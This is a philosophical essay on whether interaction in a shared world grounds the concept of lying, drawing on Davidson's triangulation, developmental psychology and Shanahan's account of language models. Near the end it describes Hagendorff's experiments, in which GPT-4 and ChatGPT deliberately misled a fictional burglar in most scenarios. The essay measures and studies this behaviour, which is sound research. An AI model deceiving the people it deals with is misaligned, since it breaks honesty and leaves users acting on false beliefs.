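# Whether learning from interaction in a shared world can ground an understanding of lying and deception

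## What lying and deception are, and what counts as understanding them

Lying is saying something one believes to be false, usually to make someone else believe it. Deception is broader and includes every way of causing a false belief in someone else, with or without words. Philosophers have argued over the exact definitions since Augustine, and psychologists study when children begin to lie and to see through lies. Both groups also face the question of how anyone learns what a lie is, which now arises for machines too. One answer starts from the fact that an agent that shares an environment with others can check what they tell it against what it finds.

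Suppose Anna tells Ben that the key is in the left box, and Ben opens it and finds no key. He has learned that her statement was false, but not that she lied. Somebody may have moved the key since she last saw it, she may have confused left and right, or she may have been teasing him. Whether she lied depends on what she believed, which opening the box doesn't reveal. Being misled also doesn't always make a listener wary. *Epistemology for Beginners*, a paper on how children aged two to five represent falsity, reviews experiments in which three-year-olds kept trusting an ill-disposed informant for up to ten trials, even though the informant had been misleading them. When three-year-olds have to repeat a false statement, they also tend to correct it, as if the speaker had said the true thing.

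### Lying, deceiving and misleading

No definition of lying is universally accepted, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives one as traditional: to lie is to state to another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it. This definition sets four conditions. The speaker must make a statement, so a false smile or a wig is not a lie. She must believe the statement is false. She must address it to somebody, and she must intend that person to believe it, which excludes jokes, irony and lines in a play. The third condition has the odd consequence that nobody can lie to a listener they believe cannot understand them. The encyclopedia lists goldfish, dogs and robots as examples of such listeners, but also records the objection that one can lie to an animal or a robot.

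The corresponding traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing somebody to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed. If Anna lies to Ben and he does not believe her, she has not deceived him. Deception also does not require a statement. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though for a journey in order to catch a thief. Some philosophers add that the deceiver must cause the belief through evidence. On this view, a surgeon who implants a belief in vampires by operating on a patient's brain has not deceived the patient, but somebody who writes a fraudulent book about vampires has deceived the readers it convinces. Others do not require intention, so they allow that people can deceive by accident. Some writers define deception by its function alone, with no condition about minds.

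A speaker can also deceive with true words. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from the linguistic literature, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary says nothing she believes false, so on the traditional definition she misleads John without lying to him. Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Lying Without Saying Something False?*, cite research suggesting that people's ordinary concept of lying includes some indirect deception of this kind. Whether or not such cases count as lying, they limit what a listener can learn by checking, since John could confirm Valentino's illness with a doctor and still not find out that Mary had seen him.

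### The lie that happens to be true

A statement that a speaker wants her listener to accept may be true or false, and in either case she may believe it to be true or false, which gives four possibilities.

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes it true | Accurate report | Honest mistake |
| The speaker believes it false | Lie that happens to be true | Ordinary lie |

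The standard illustration of the awkward case, in the bottom-left cell, is Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", set in the Spanish Civil War. The Fascists have sentenced Pablo Ibbieta to death and want to know where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Pablo believes that Gris is with his cousins, but tells the officers that he is in the cemetery. Gris, however, has quarrelled with the cousin who was hiding him and, according to EBSCO's *The Wall by Jean-Paul Sartre*, has taken refuge in the cemetery, where the soldiers find and kill him. Pablo said what he believed false and meant the officers to believe it. On the traditional definition he lied, although what he said was true and he deceived nobody about where Gris was.

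The case shows that whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker's state of mind, not on the facts. Checking a statement against the world can therefore be a poor test for lying. The officers went to look, found their man, and had good reason to think Pablo was honest. An honest mistake produces the opposite error, because the listener's search fails even though the speaker is blameless. A listener who equates lies with statements that fail the check will therefore misjudge two of the four cells.

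Not everyone accepts that a lie can be true. In *The Truth about Lying* (2015), Turri and Turri gave people a story modelled on Sartre's, in which Jacob tries to send federal agents to the wrong place but accidentally sends them to the right one. Asked only whether he lied or told the truth, 78 per cent said he lied. When a second group could choose among finer descriptions, 88 per cent said he tried to tell a lie but failed to tell one. In a third experiment, 10 per cent said he actually lied, and the rest said he only thought he did. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie must be false, and that the first result came from people taking Jacob's perspective or voicing disapproval.

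Alex Wiegmann and colleagues replied in 2016 that the finer descriptions had confused people about what they were judging. They kept the wording but added to each option that the statement turned out to be true, and 72 per cent in one version and 81 per cent in the other said that Jacob lied. They also tried the "tried but failed" format on a man who makes a promise and then cannot keep it. Most people chose the answer that he had failed to make a promise, which is plainly wrong, so the format provides poor evidence about lies. The view that lying depends on what the speaker believes is therefore better supported, at least for English-speaking adults.

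### Must a liar aim to deceive?

Philosophers argue more about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated on an exam and tells the dean that he did not. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, but the dean punishes only those who confess, so the student denies it with no hope of being believed. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie. If it is a lie, the traditional definition is too narrow. Carson proposes that it is a lie because the student vouches for the truth of a statement he does not believe.

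Defenders of the traditional definition can reply that the student does have some deceptive aim, such as making the listener slightly less certain, or that he doesn't really assert anything, since both parties treat his words as a move in a procedure. In *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, Krstić constructs cases designed to avoid both replies. Artie, a bar owner, knows that Tony committed a murder but dares not testify. He believes that he blushes always and only when he lies, and that the police know this. So he tells them where Tony has gone, adds that Tony definitely did not commit the crime, and hopes to blush. The police do not already know the truth, and Artie wants them to learn it from his lie. A critic can still say that Artie asserts nothing, because he does not aim to give the police a reason to believe his words. Krstić answers that some sincere speakers lack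 that aim too. But Artie's plan comes close to using the sentence as a code, and somebody who hears it that way will not call it a lie.

On either view, a liar says something he does not believe, so understanding lying requires being able to think about a speaker's beliefs. One view adds that the liar must aim to deceive, and the other that he must offer something like a guarantee that what he says is true. Several definitions combine the two and treat a lie as a betrayal of trust that the speaker has invited.

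### Four achievements and the evidence for each

Understanding lying means being able to tell a lie from an error or a joke, both in oneself and in others, including in situations that did not come up during learning. People who argue about whether a child, an animal or a machine can do this often treat four different achievements as one.

An agent's behaviour may mislead others. To show that it does, an observer needs to compare what receivers do with and without the agent's signal, and find out who gains. For example, if the signal leads receivers to the wrong box and the sender keeps the contents of the right one, the behaviour misleads them, but this doesn't show what the sender thinks or whether it thinks at all.

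Intending that somebody believe something false requires more. Heinrich and Liszkowski (2021) describe the liar as trying to give another person a false view of the facts, so that the person acts in a way that doesn't obstruct the liar's own goal. Suppose a child keeps the sweet whenever she says "left" and the seeker goes left. She may be trying to change what the seeker believes, or she may have learned only that saying "left" lets her keep the sweet. An experimenter can distinguish these by changing what the seeker has seen and checking whether the child's deception changes with it. If the child has seen the seeker watch the sweet go into the right-hand box, a child who is aiming at beliefs should drop the lie or look for another trick, while a child who has learned only that the word works will say it again.

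Recognising somebody else's lie is a different skill, and ordinary lies are a bad test of it. They are false, so a child who uses "lie" to mean "false statement" will identify them correctly. Better tests are honest mistakes, which are false but sincere, and true lies, which are true but meant to deceive. *If someone is wrong but sincere, is it a lie?* (Cantarero, Król and colleagues, 2025) used comic strips to vary truth and intention separately for 194 children. Both age groups had the word "lie", but the younger children leaned towards a different concept. The five- and six-year-olds were more likely to call a statement a lie if it was false, while the nine- and ten-year-olds gave more weight to what the speaker intended.

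Finally, an agent may grasp that a lie breaches trust or breaks a rule. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* distinguishes condemning a lie that nobody believed and that hurt nobody from condemning a statement for the harm it leads to, as when somebody drinks dirty water after hearing that it is clean. Blame for the harm alone does not show a grasp of lying, since people can also be blamed for the harm done by a careless push. Better evidence is that the agent blames a liar even when the lie had no effect, and blames a mistake less than a lie that did the same harm. The evidence would be stronger if the agent also withheld blame where no one invited trust, as in Carson's example of two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their highest price and expect the same of each other. Somebody who knew only the rule "do not say false things" would condemn them both.

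People, too, can have some of these abilities without the others. An adult who always gives himself away when he lies may be excellent at spotting other people's lies, and a successful swindler may see nothing wrong in what he does.

### Grounding, shared worlds and other minds

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed a general form of the question of how an agent could acquire these abilities, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of a language they don't know finds only more unknown words, and looking those up leads to others, without end. Something other than more symbols must connect at least some words to what they are about, and this connection is called grounding. Harnad proposed that it comes from the capacity to perceive and act, which lets a learner pick out the things that words name and respond to them appropriately.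 He thought only some words need this contact, because a learner who has enough grounded words can learn new ones from definitions made of them.

This account explains "key" and "box" more easily than "lie", which has no object to point at. If a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, a learner might pick up the word from that definition, provided she already understands "statement", "believe" and "false". An empty box may help her learn "false" if someone has told her the key is inside. It is much less clear what in her surroundings could help her learn "believe".

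Two features of her situation might matter: the shared world and the interaction. A shared world is an environment that speaker and listener both perceive and act in, so they can compare a statement with the thing it is about. Interaction is an exchange in which each party's actions change what the other does next, unlike learning from a fixed record. The two usually occur together, but they need not. Two people who have only exchanged letters interact without seeing the same surroundings, and somebody watching a film of Anna and Ben can see the boxes but cannot ask Anna anything.

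Understanding "believe" also requires what psychologists call theory of mind, which D'Esterre et al. (2019) define as the understanding that others have beliefs, intentions and desires that may differ from one's own. The classic test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. The child hearing the story must say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he returns. To answer correctly, she has to go by what Maxi believes rather than what she knows. A child who lacks the idea of a false belief will point to the cupboard where the chocolate is now.

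Heinrich and Liszkowski report that most research finds children begin to lie at about the age at which they pass the spoken version of this task, around four, but they point out that the evidence on both sides depends heavily on verbal instructions and answers. The task bears directly on the table above, because a child who passes has what she needs to see that Maxi is making an honest mistake if he tells his sister the chocolate is in the first cupboard. Passing is a step towards recognising lies, but for that she must also compare what the speaker believes with what he says.

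### Four views

There are four competing views about what else an agent needs. Some philosophers hold that only creatures who respond to one another and to the same objects can get the idea that a belief or statement might be false, and so the idea of a lie. Others hold that text is enough, because people have written so much about lies, and told so many in writing, that a system trained to predict their words can learn the concept. A third view is that deception requires no understanding, only signals and a conflict of interest between the sender and the receiver who acts on them. A fourth is that nobody can lie, or understand what a lie is, without having something at stake and having to answer to others for what they say.

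## The view that a world shared with others supplies the idea of falsehood

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave an early version of this view in section 249 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asks what makes people so sure that a baby's smile is not a pretence, and adds in brackets that lying is a language-game people have to learn like any other. For him, a language-game is an activity in which words have a use, such as giving orders or telling jokes. In the next section he asks why a dog cannot simulate pain. Somebody could perhaps train a dog to howl when nothing hurts, but Wittgenstein thought this would not be real simulation, because the necessary surroundings are missing (quoted in Hauptli 2012, *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*).

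He doesn't describe those surroundings in the passage, but some are easy to suggest. People comfort those in pain, let them off work, and sometimes suspect them of pretending. A child who fakes a stomach ache to stay home from school relies on all of this, unlike a dog that howls only because it expects a biscuit. Lying would need a similar setting, in which people tell each other things and act on what they hear.

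### Whether lying is a separate thing to learn

John Searle, an American philosopher of language, thought Wittgenstein was wrong to say that lying has to be learned separately. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, sets out the rules for making an assertion. The speaker commits herself to the truth of what she says and to believing it, she must be able to offer evidence or reasons for it, and it must not already be obvious to both her and her listener. A liar breaks the rule about belief. Since a rule already determines what counts as breaking it, Searle argued, somebody who has learned to assert things doesn't also need to be taught to lie. He thought fiction was more sophisticated than lying because it depends on extra conventions, which allow a novelist to write sentences that look like assertions without committing herself to any of them. Somebody who didn't know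 those conventions would take a novel for a set of lies.

Wittgenstein's 1946–47 lectures on philosophical psychology suggest an answer, because they explain lying by the speaker's motive. Cheating at chess is similar. A player who knows how the bishop moves also knows, without separate teaching, which bishop moves are illegal. But a cheat makes an illegal move on purpose and counts on her opponent not noticing. To recognise this, an onlooker must know something about what players want. Searle seems right that the rule for assertion already determines what an insincere assertion is. But the rule doesn't explain why anyone would make one, and a learner could plausibly pick that up only by living with people who have reasons to lie.

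Both philosophers hold that lying depends on a practice of telling the truth. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about orders in a remark that Hauptli also quotes. People sometimes disobey orders, but if nobody ever obeyed one, the concept of an order would have lost its purpose. Likewise, if what people said never had anything to do with what they believed, listeners would stop paying attention and lying would be pointless.

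### Two creatures and one object

None of this explains how a learner first gets the idea that a statement or belief can be false. The American philosopher Donald Davidson tried to explain it in a series of essays beginning with "Rational Animals" (1982). In a passage that Ludwig (2011) discusses in *Triangulation Triangulated*, Davidson imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket and being surprised to find none. His surprise involves seeing that his earlier belief was false, and so involves the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what he believes. Davidson held that nobody can have beliefs without this idea, because a belief can be correct or incorrect and a believer has to understand that.

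It isn't obvious how anyone could acquire such an idea. A person cannot step outside his own mind to compare his beliefs with the world. When he feels in his pocket, he only gets another belief, that the pocket is empty. James (2016), in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, reads Davidson's theory of triangulation as an answer to this difficulty.

The name "triangulation" comes from surveying. From one spot, a surveyor can tell in which direction a tree lies but not how far away it is. If he walks to a second spot and takes another bearing, he can calculate the distance to the tree from the two angles and the distance he walked. Davidson thought the idea of objective truth also needs two positions, but that the second has to belong to another creature. Language connects the two creatures, as the measured baseline connects the surveyor's two spots.

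A case that James takes from the debate between Davidson and his critics shows how this is supposed to work. A linguist is learning a language that nobody has translated. She notices that a speaker uses the word "gavagai" when rabbits appear. Both of them react to rabbits and to each other, so she comes to expect a rabbit when he says the word. One day she sees a rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", but he shakes his head because a tree is blocking his view. Their reactions no longer match, and she has to explain why. Perhaps the word doesn't mean "rabbit", but if that translation has worked well until now, it makes more sense to suppose that he wrongly thinks there is no rabbit there. To consider this explanation, she has to distinguish how things are from how he takes them to be.

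Ludwig explains why such cases are bound to arise. An interpreter who knows neither what a speaker means nor what he believes must start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings and mostly rational. These assumptions sometimes conflict, because two people see the world from different places. The interpreter can then often interpret the speaker as more rational by supposing that he has made a mistake. Davidson called occasions when reactions fail to match "the entering wedge for correction".

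He argues that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the idea that a belief may be false. To have that idea, it needs occasions in its experience to apply it, and only communicating with someone else about a shared world provides them. On this view, a creature that had never communicated could not have beliefs. It also could have no idea of a false statement, and therefore no idea of a lie.

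The step about communication is somewhat intuitive. A lone creature whose expectation fails can replace it with a new one and never has to consider both together. When two people disagree, however, both views are present at once and cannot both be right, and neither person can remove the other's view by changing her own mind.

Davidson thought that interaction gives creatures a concept of error only if they talk to each other. In an example from Verheggen's (2017) *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, two lionesses hunt a gazelle together, each watching and adjusting to the gazelle and the other lioness. This is already a triangle, but because the lionesses do not talk to each other, Davidson did not credit them with a concept of a gazelle, let alone a concept of error.

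### What a thought is about

Davidson used the triangle to support two easily confused claims. One is that it gives people the idea of objective truth, and the other is that it settles what their thoughts are about. When a child says "cow", the causes of the word include the cow, the light that travelled from it to her eye, the signals in her nerves, and whatever caused the cow itself. Davidson therefore had to explain why the child is talking about the cow and not about one of the word's other causes. His answer was that the causes of her reaction and of her teacher's reaction meet at the cow. He thought "it takes two to triangulate" because a lone creature's reactions could not pick out the cow in this way.

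Ludwig objects that two people's reactions have many causes in common. Suppose two people watch the television news and exclaim at the same moment. Their exclamations are both caused by the screen, the signal that reaches the set, the events in the studio, and whatever happened on the other side of the world. Watching together every night doesn't help, since the same chain of causes recurs each time. Adding a second viewer therefore does little to solve the original problem.

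One can reply that people find some things more noticeable than others, and that viewers naturally talk about what the news shows and not about the signal. Ludwig accepts that this is how people understand one another. But the reply assumes that human minds tend to find the same things alike, and Davidson wanted the triangle to determine what the two creatures' thoughts are about without assuming anything about what they think. Ludwig adds that other animals may find very different things noticeable, including smells or changes in magnetic fields. So two creatures can live in the same surroundings without sharing a world in the relevant sense, if they don't sort the things around them in roughly the same way.

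Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, reaches a similar result with a different argument. He imagines that a speaker's word "banana" refers to the stimulations that bananas tend to produce, and not to bananas. Such stimulations are present, at least potentially, wherever and only where there is a banana, so sentences about one are true exactly when sentences about the other are. This holds even for "this banana is ripe", if "ripe" is reinterpreted to match. Nothing that two speakers say or do could rule this reading out. Montminy doesn't find this alarming, because philosophers had already accepted, following W. V. O. Quine, that nothing settles whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, and nobody concluded that people therefore have no thoughts.

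Verheggen, who defends Davidson, gives up this part of his argument. She thinks even a creature that has never interacted with anyone can count as reacting to things around it rather than to its own nerves. She sees a harder problem in determining which aspect of a thing a word refers to. Somebody who says "table" in front of a table might mean the piece of furniture, its colour, its shape or its material. No regularity in her behaviour settles this, because the things she reacts to will always have many features in common. The speaker herself must treat some cases as the same and others as different, and to do that she must be able to get it wrong. On this reading, Davidson's two claims must be accepted or rejected together, because a speaker's words can't have settled meanings unless she already has the idea of a mistake.

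### Crusoe's stick, pond and horse

The argument then depends on whether somebody who has always been alone could have the idea of falsehood. Montminy imagines a Robinson Crusoe who, unlike the one in the novel, has spent his whole life alone on the island, and describes three ways this Crusoe could discover that he was wrong.

Robinson sees a stick standing half in water and takes it to be bent. Later he looks at it from another angle and it seems straight, so at least one of the impressions must be wrong. He has watched many stones sink after throwing them into the pond, so he expects the next one to sink, but the pond has frozen overnight and the stone bounces. When a horse in the distance seems to have three legs, he can imagine going closer and finding that it has four. He doesn't need anybody else to point out the mistake in any of these cases.

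Ludwig has a similar example, in which somebody mistakes a shape on a hillside for a man, then walks up to it and finds a small withered tree. Men don't turn into trees, so he has to give up one of his beliefs. In effect the walker triangulates with himself, because he sees one object from two perspectives, first from the path and then from the hillside. Ludwig also argues that even if a second creature were necessary, it would not have to speak. People readily say that a dog barking at the foot of a tree wrongly thinks the squirrel is up there, and this explains the dog's behaviour well. Davidson doubted that a dog's behaviour is rich enough to support beliefs with such precise contents. Ludwig replies that this shows only that human words are too fine-grained for the dog's thoughts, not that the dog has none.

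Such cases show that a solitary person would have plenty of use for the idea of falsehood, but it is less clear whether they would give him the idea. Ludwig himself says that the walker in the hillside case need not have the concept of belief, only that he could apply it there if he did. Robinson could likewise stop expecting stones to sink in cold weather without thinking that he had been wrong.

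Montminy uses the same observation against Davidson's argument from surprise. Davidson claimed that having beliefs requires being capable of surprise, and that surprise requires thinking that one's earlier belief was false. Montminy answers that "surprise" has to mean something different in each half of the argument. Perhaps every believer can be surprised in the sense of being startled and changing its expectations, but this requires no thoughts about beliefs. Surprise in the sense of recognising one's own error does require such thoughts, but there is no reason to suppose that every believer is capable of it. A cat that jumps when its bowl turns out to be empty may have had a belief about the bowl without any idea of a false belief.

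This reply helps the case for animals and infants more than the case for Robinson. It separates belief from the idea of falsehood, so animals and infants can have beliefs, contrary to Davidson's conclusion. But understanding lies also requires the idea of falsehood, and a creature that only adjusts when things go wrong is still some way from understanding that what it was told was false.

Montminy also distinguishes having interacted with others from being able to interact with them. Suppose Robinson looks at a banana and says "banana" on the day before he meets Friday, and does the same on the day after. On Davidson's view, he says something about bananas only on the second day. Montminy can't see why this difference in Robinson's past should matter so much. He compares the idea of truth with colour. Perhaps being red is a matter of how a surface would look to normal observers, but it doesn't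 follow that a surface isn't red until somebody has looked at it. Similarly, Robinson's responses may count as right or wrong only because somebody could compare them with her own, but nobody need have done so.

### The empty blackberry bush

Verheggen replies to the case of the surprised solitary in a passage that Ludwig (2020) quotes in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*. A woman who has always lived alone has been picking blackberries from a particular bush. One day she finds none there and is frustrated. She could equally conclude that her belief about the bush was false or that she took a wrong turn and this is a different bush. Verheggen argues that either conclusion will be correct by her own lights, since nothing apart from her own verdict makes one of them right. Wittgenstein makes the same point about a man who keeps a diary of a private sensation and has no independent way to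 check whether he has recognised it correctly. Wittgenstein says that whatever seems right to the man will be right, which means that we cannot speak of "right" here.

Now suppose two people arrive at the bush. One insists that it is the bush they picked from last week and that the berries have gone. The other thinks they have taken a wrong turn. Neither can settle the matter alone, so they have to work it out together. Verheggen holds that this forces them to distinguish what seems to be so from what is so. She adds that the dispute must be in language, because somebody who "settled" a disagreement with an animal would again be settling it alone.

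Ludwig finds two weaknesses in this argument. First, the lone blackberry picker can act on her conclusion, and she may well find out if it is wrong. If she decides that she took a wrong turn, she can walk back to the stream and look for the right path. The diary keeper can't do anything comparable with his sensation, so Wittgenstein's point applies better to him than to her. Second, the two people at the bush can disagree only if they already have thoughts and some idea of being right or wrong. If we can assume that about them, we should be able to assume it about the woman on her own.

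He then constructs a case to test whether a second person adds anything. An exact duplicate of an adult human, whom Ludwig calls Robin, forms by chance on a desert island. She has never met anyone, but she behaves just as the original would. She builds a shelter, returns to a bush, seems annoyed at finding it empty and says she recognises it by a nearby rock. In a second version of the story, a duplicate of the original's best friend, Friday, forms on the other side of the island, and the two eventually meet and argue about whether they have been to this bush before. If someone could interpret Robin's behaviour on her own in some wildly different way, with nothing to settle which interpretation was right, they could do the same for Friday. Ludwig suggests that when the two meet, the wild interpretations ought to fit together just as well as the ordinary ones do. So if the facts about a lone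 person don't settle what she thinks, adding a second person doesn't settle it either.

This is persuasive, though not quite a proof, since Ludwig assumes that two odd interpretations would keep fitting together through every later conversation. Verheggen accepts that her account is circular, because it explains meaning by appeal to people who already speak meaningfully, and she claims only that it provides necessary conditions for meaning, not sufficient ones. But if the account can't independently explain how two people get the idea of error, it is hard to see how it can show that a lone person couldn't get it.

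The argument therefore fails to show that interaction is necessary for the idea of falsehood. Interaction isn't sufficient either, because by Davidson's own account the lionesses have it. The argument does support the claim that interaction helps. Alone, Robinson finds out that he was wrong only when he happens to go back to the stick or throw another stone. Friday can tell him that he is wrong about things he still feels sure of and would never have thought to check, and can keep disagreeing after Robinson changes the subject.

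Help from other people may matter more in practice than these thought experiments suggest, because they leave out learning. Montminy gives his Robinson the speech habits of an English speaker and says his argument doesn't depend on whether a solitary person could have acquired them. Robin arrives with an adult brain. Both cases concern what somebody must be like to have an idea, and neither shows that an infant could reach that state without other people. Even a Robinson who did reach it alone would have encountered only his own mistakes, never a statement its speaker believed to be false.

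### Language models and evidence from the world

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan applies a related idea to machines in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He contrasts a language model, which learns from a large body of text which words are likely to follow which, with a human infant, who learns to speak by interacting with other people and the world they share. Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda, then asks a simple question-answering program built on a language model. Both answer "Burundi". Bob knows that Alice is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes. He could also look at a map, ask somebody who has been there, or argue about it. The program can do none of this. The model inside it continues a question about Rwanda with "Burundi" by the same kind of operation that continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little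 star".

Shanahan concludes from this that something can have beliefs about the world people share only if it can revise its beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world. He considers this ability an essential part of telling truth from falsehood. The condition resembles Davidson's, but Shanahan distinguishes the two. Davidson asked whether there could be belief without language. Shanahan starts with something that already produces language and asks what else it needs for its sentences to express beliefs. His condition is also less demanding than Verheggen's, since a blackberry picker who changed her mind at the empty bush would be revising her belief in the light of evidence, even with nobody there to disagree with her.

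It matters whether the condition applies to the model alone or to the whole system around it. Shanahan thinks the model alone can never meet it, because the model only predicts sequences of words. A larger system that contains a model might. He considers one that regularly consults Wikipedia and corrects the model accordingly, and grants that talk of beliefs becomes more compelling there. But he still hesitates, because when a person looks something up, the change takes place in an animal that lives among other language users. Everyone can accept that the system differs from a person in this way, but the difference doesn't show that the system fails to revise what it represents.

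Shanahan has a more specific worry about systems that process images. A model that labels a picture "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the background, because dogs and kennels often appear together in its training pictures. The label would then have no reliable connection with the dog. Shanahan says that talk of belief would be less problematic if a system guessed what an image showed, checked its guesses, perhaps with a person's help, and then adjusted the model to avoid repeating the false ones. Most systems of the time did not do this.

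He also discusses SayCan, a robot system from 2022. If a user reports a spill, the language model suggests actions such as finding a sponge, and a separate component uses the robot's sensors to estimate which actions are currently possible. The system acts in the physical world, but its language model learned words from text alone, and the robot uses language for little more than taking instructions and describing its next step.

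Developers have since made search, image input and the running of programs ordinary parts of systems built on language models, so the condition needs to be reconsidered. Programming is the clearest case. A coding agent writes a program, runs a test and, if the test fails, receives an error message and rewrites the program. The test's outcome doesn't depend on which words usually follow which, and it can contradict what the agent has just produced. This looks like revision in response to evidence, within a small world of files and programs. People share that world, since a programmer and an agent can open and change the same file and respond to each other's changes. If the agent produces a message that a fault is gone but the programmer finds that the program still crashes, both have access to the program they disagree about.

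The other additions meet the condition less fully. A search mostly returns what other people have written, which may be false. People also get most of their beliefs about distant countries this way, however. With images, an experimenter can test Shanahan's worry by removing the dog and leaving the kennel. If the answer remains "dog", the system was never responding to the dog. A robot gets evidence whenever its gripper closes on nothing, but it matters which part of the system changes as a result. In a design like SayCan's, the component that reads the sensors can rule out an action while the language model still rates it as useful.

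It also matters how long a revision lasts. A coding agent may correct a mistake during one task and repeat it in the next, because the failed test changed only the text the agent was working from, not the model. Reinforcement learning can make the change more permanent, because rewarding a model during training for programs that pass their tests alters the model itself. Shanahan argued that a model trained on human ratings still predicts likely words, but now the likely words that raters approve of. That argument is weaker when the reward comes from a test, because whether a program passes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

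Even a system that revised its beliefs reliably and permanently might lack the idea of falsehood. Montminy's startled creature also changes its expectations when things go wrong. To have the idea, an agent would at least need to distinguish a belief that was false from one that was true until things changed. Someone who believed last night that she had a coin in her pocket may find the pocket empty today. She may remember that she spent the coin this morning, in which case her belief was true when she held it, or she may realise that she never had the coin. A creature that only updates will treat these cases alike, since the pocket is empty in both.

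An experimenter could look for this difference in a coding agent. Suppose the agent reports that a file contains a certain setting, and the setting turns out to be missing. In one version of the experiment, a colleague deleted it after the report, and the file's history records the deletion. In the other, the agent misread the file. An agent that grasps the difference should maintain in the first version that its report was true when it made it. In the second, it should withdraw the report and recheck whatever else it took from the same reading.

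## The view that learning from text is enough

Someone can accept that lying makes sense only where people tell each other things and check them, yet deny that every learner has to take part in this to understand lying. Other people have already taken part and written down what happened. Novels, letters, court transcripts, advice columns and newspaper corrections contain many cases in which somebody lied, somebody else found out, and people argued about how bad it was. A language model trained to predict such text learns from these exchanges without taking part in them.

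Readers can also learn from text what Anna believed, which Ben could not learn by opening the box. If Anna hides the key in the right-hand box in a story, sends Ben to the left one and hopes he will give up, the reader learns the fact, her belief, her statement and her motive together. Diaries and confessions provide the same information about real liars, though a confession may itself be false. Stories also include cases that few people meet in life, such as Pablo's lie that happened to be true.

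The concept of lying is also easier to learn from text because it depends on how a statement relates to belief, intention and trust, not on any colour, shape or sound. People describe these relations in words all the time. Learners can also find out a good deal from others about things they haven't experienced, as blind people's knowledge of sight suggests.

Predicting text may even require some grasp of these relations. Suppose that in a story Anna hides a key in the right box and sends Ben to the left one. Ben will probably open the left box if he believes her, but if he saw her hide the key, he will probably open the right box or ask why she is lying. A system that continues thousands of different stories correctly must somehow keep track of where the key is separately from where Ben thinks it is. It might do this with something like the concept of belief or with a large stock of shallower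 patterns that usually give the same answer, and only testing it on unfamiliar cases can show which.

### Concepts as roles in reasoning

Inferentialism, a theory that the American philosopher Robert Brandom set out in detail in the 1990s, suits this view well. It explains a word's meaning by how people reason with it, rather than starting from a link between the word and a thing. Someone grasps a concept when they know what follows from applying it, what would justify applying it and what would rule it out. If Anna lied to Ben about where a key was, it follows that she told him something she did not believe and that he has a reason to trust her less. It doesn't follow that the key was somewhere else, since a lie can happen to be true. If she believed the key was where she said, she did not lie. On this theory, someone who reasons correctly in these ways about new cases has the concept of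 a lie, however they learned it.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that inferentialism fits language models better than theories that define a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it is true. One advantage, they say, is that an inferentialist need not first decide whether a model has intentions or consciousness. They hold that truth in a language model is relative to its training data, and they propose a consensus theory of truth for these models, based partly on the training stage in which people rate a model's answers.

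The consensus theory makes lying harder to explain. Suppose everyone in a village believes that the bridge is safe, and an engineer who has found a crack in it tells them it is safe. His statement agrees with the consensus, so the theory counts it as true. He is still lying, because he believes it is false. He knows that the villagers all agree with his statement, but he believes that the bridge may fall down whatever anyone thinks. To understand his lie, a learner needs the idea that a statement can be false whatever people believe, and the consensus theory leaves that idea out.

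Inferentialists don't have to accept that theory. Brandom's own account includes moves from perception to statements and from statements to action, so seeing the crack helps justify "the bridge is unsafe". But a model trained on text alone can't make those moves, so it can have at most the part of the concept that connects sentences with other sentences.

### The burglar and the two rooms

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, ran a well-known early test of whether models can use such connections. One scenario puts the model in a house with a burglar. One room contains a cheap item and another an extremely expensive one, and only the model is told which is which. The burglar asks where the expensive item is, and the model, whose goal in the scenario is to prevent the theft, must point to a room. In another scenario, the model can label either of two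 boxes "extremely expensive item" before the burglar arrives.

Hagendorff wrote the basic scenarios from scratch because existing ones might have been in the models' training data. He then used GPT-4 to produce 120 variants of each and reversed the order of the options. Among the ten models he tested, GPT-4 sent the burglar to the wrong room in 98 per cent of cases and mislabelled the box in 100 per cent. ChatGPT did so in 90 and 98 per cent, respectively. The much older GPT-2 XL performed at chance, averaging 50 per cent across the deception tasks, and a version of GPT-3 averaged 63 per cent.

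In a harder version, the burglar expects a trick, so the way to deceive him is to point out the right room, since he will go to the other one. The models did poorly on this version, although they improved when prompted to reason step by step. Yet when Hagendorff asked GPT-4 where somebody warned of a trick would look, it answered correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases. It could predict the effect of the warning when asked, but often failed to use that prediction in choosing what to say.

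These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The scores also don't isolate the effect of learning from text. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were much larger than GPT-2 and had further training based on human ratings, while GPT-2 had learned only to predict text. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. The same problem applies to today's models, which developers train further with rewards, often in interactive settings.

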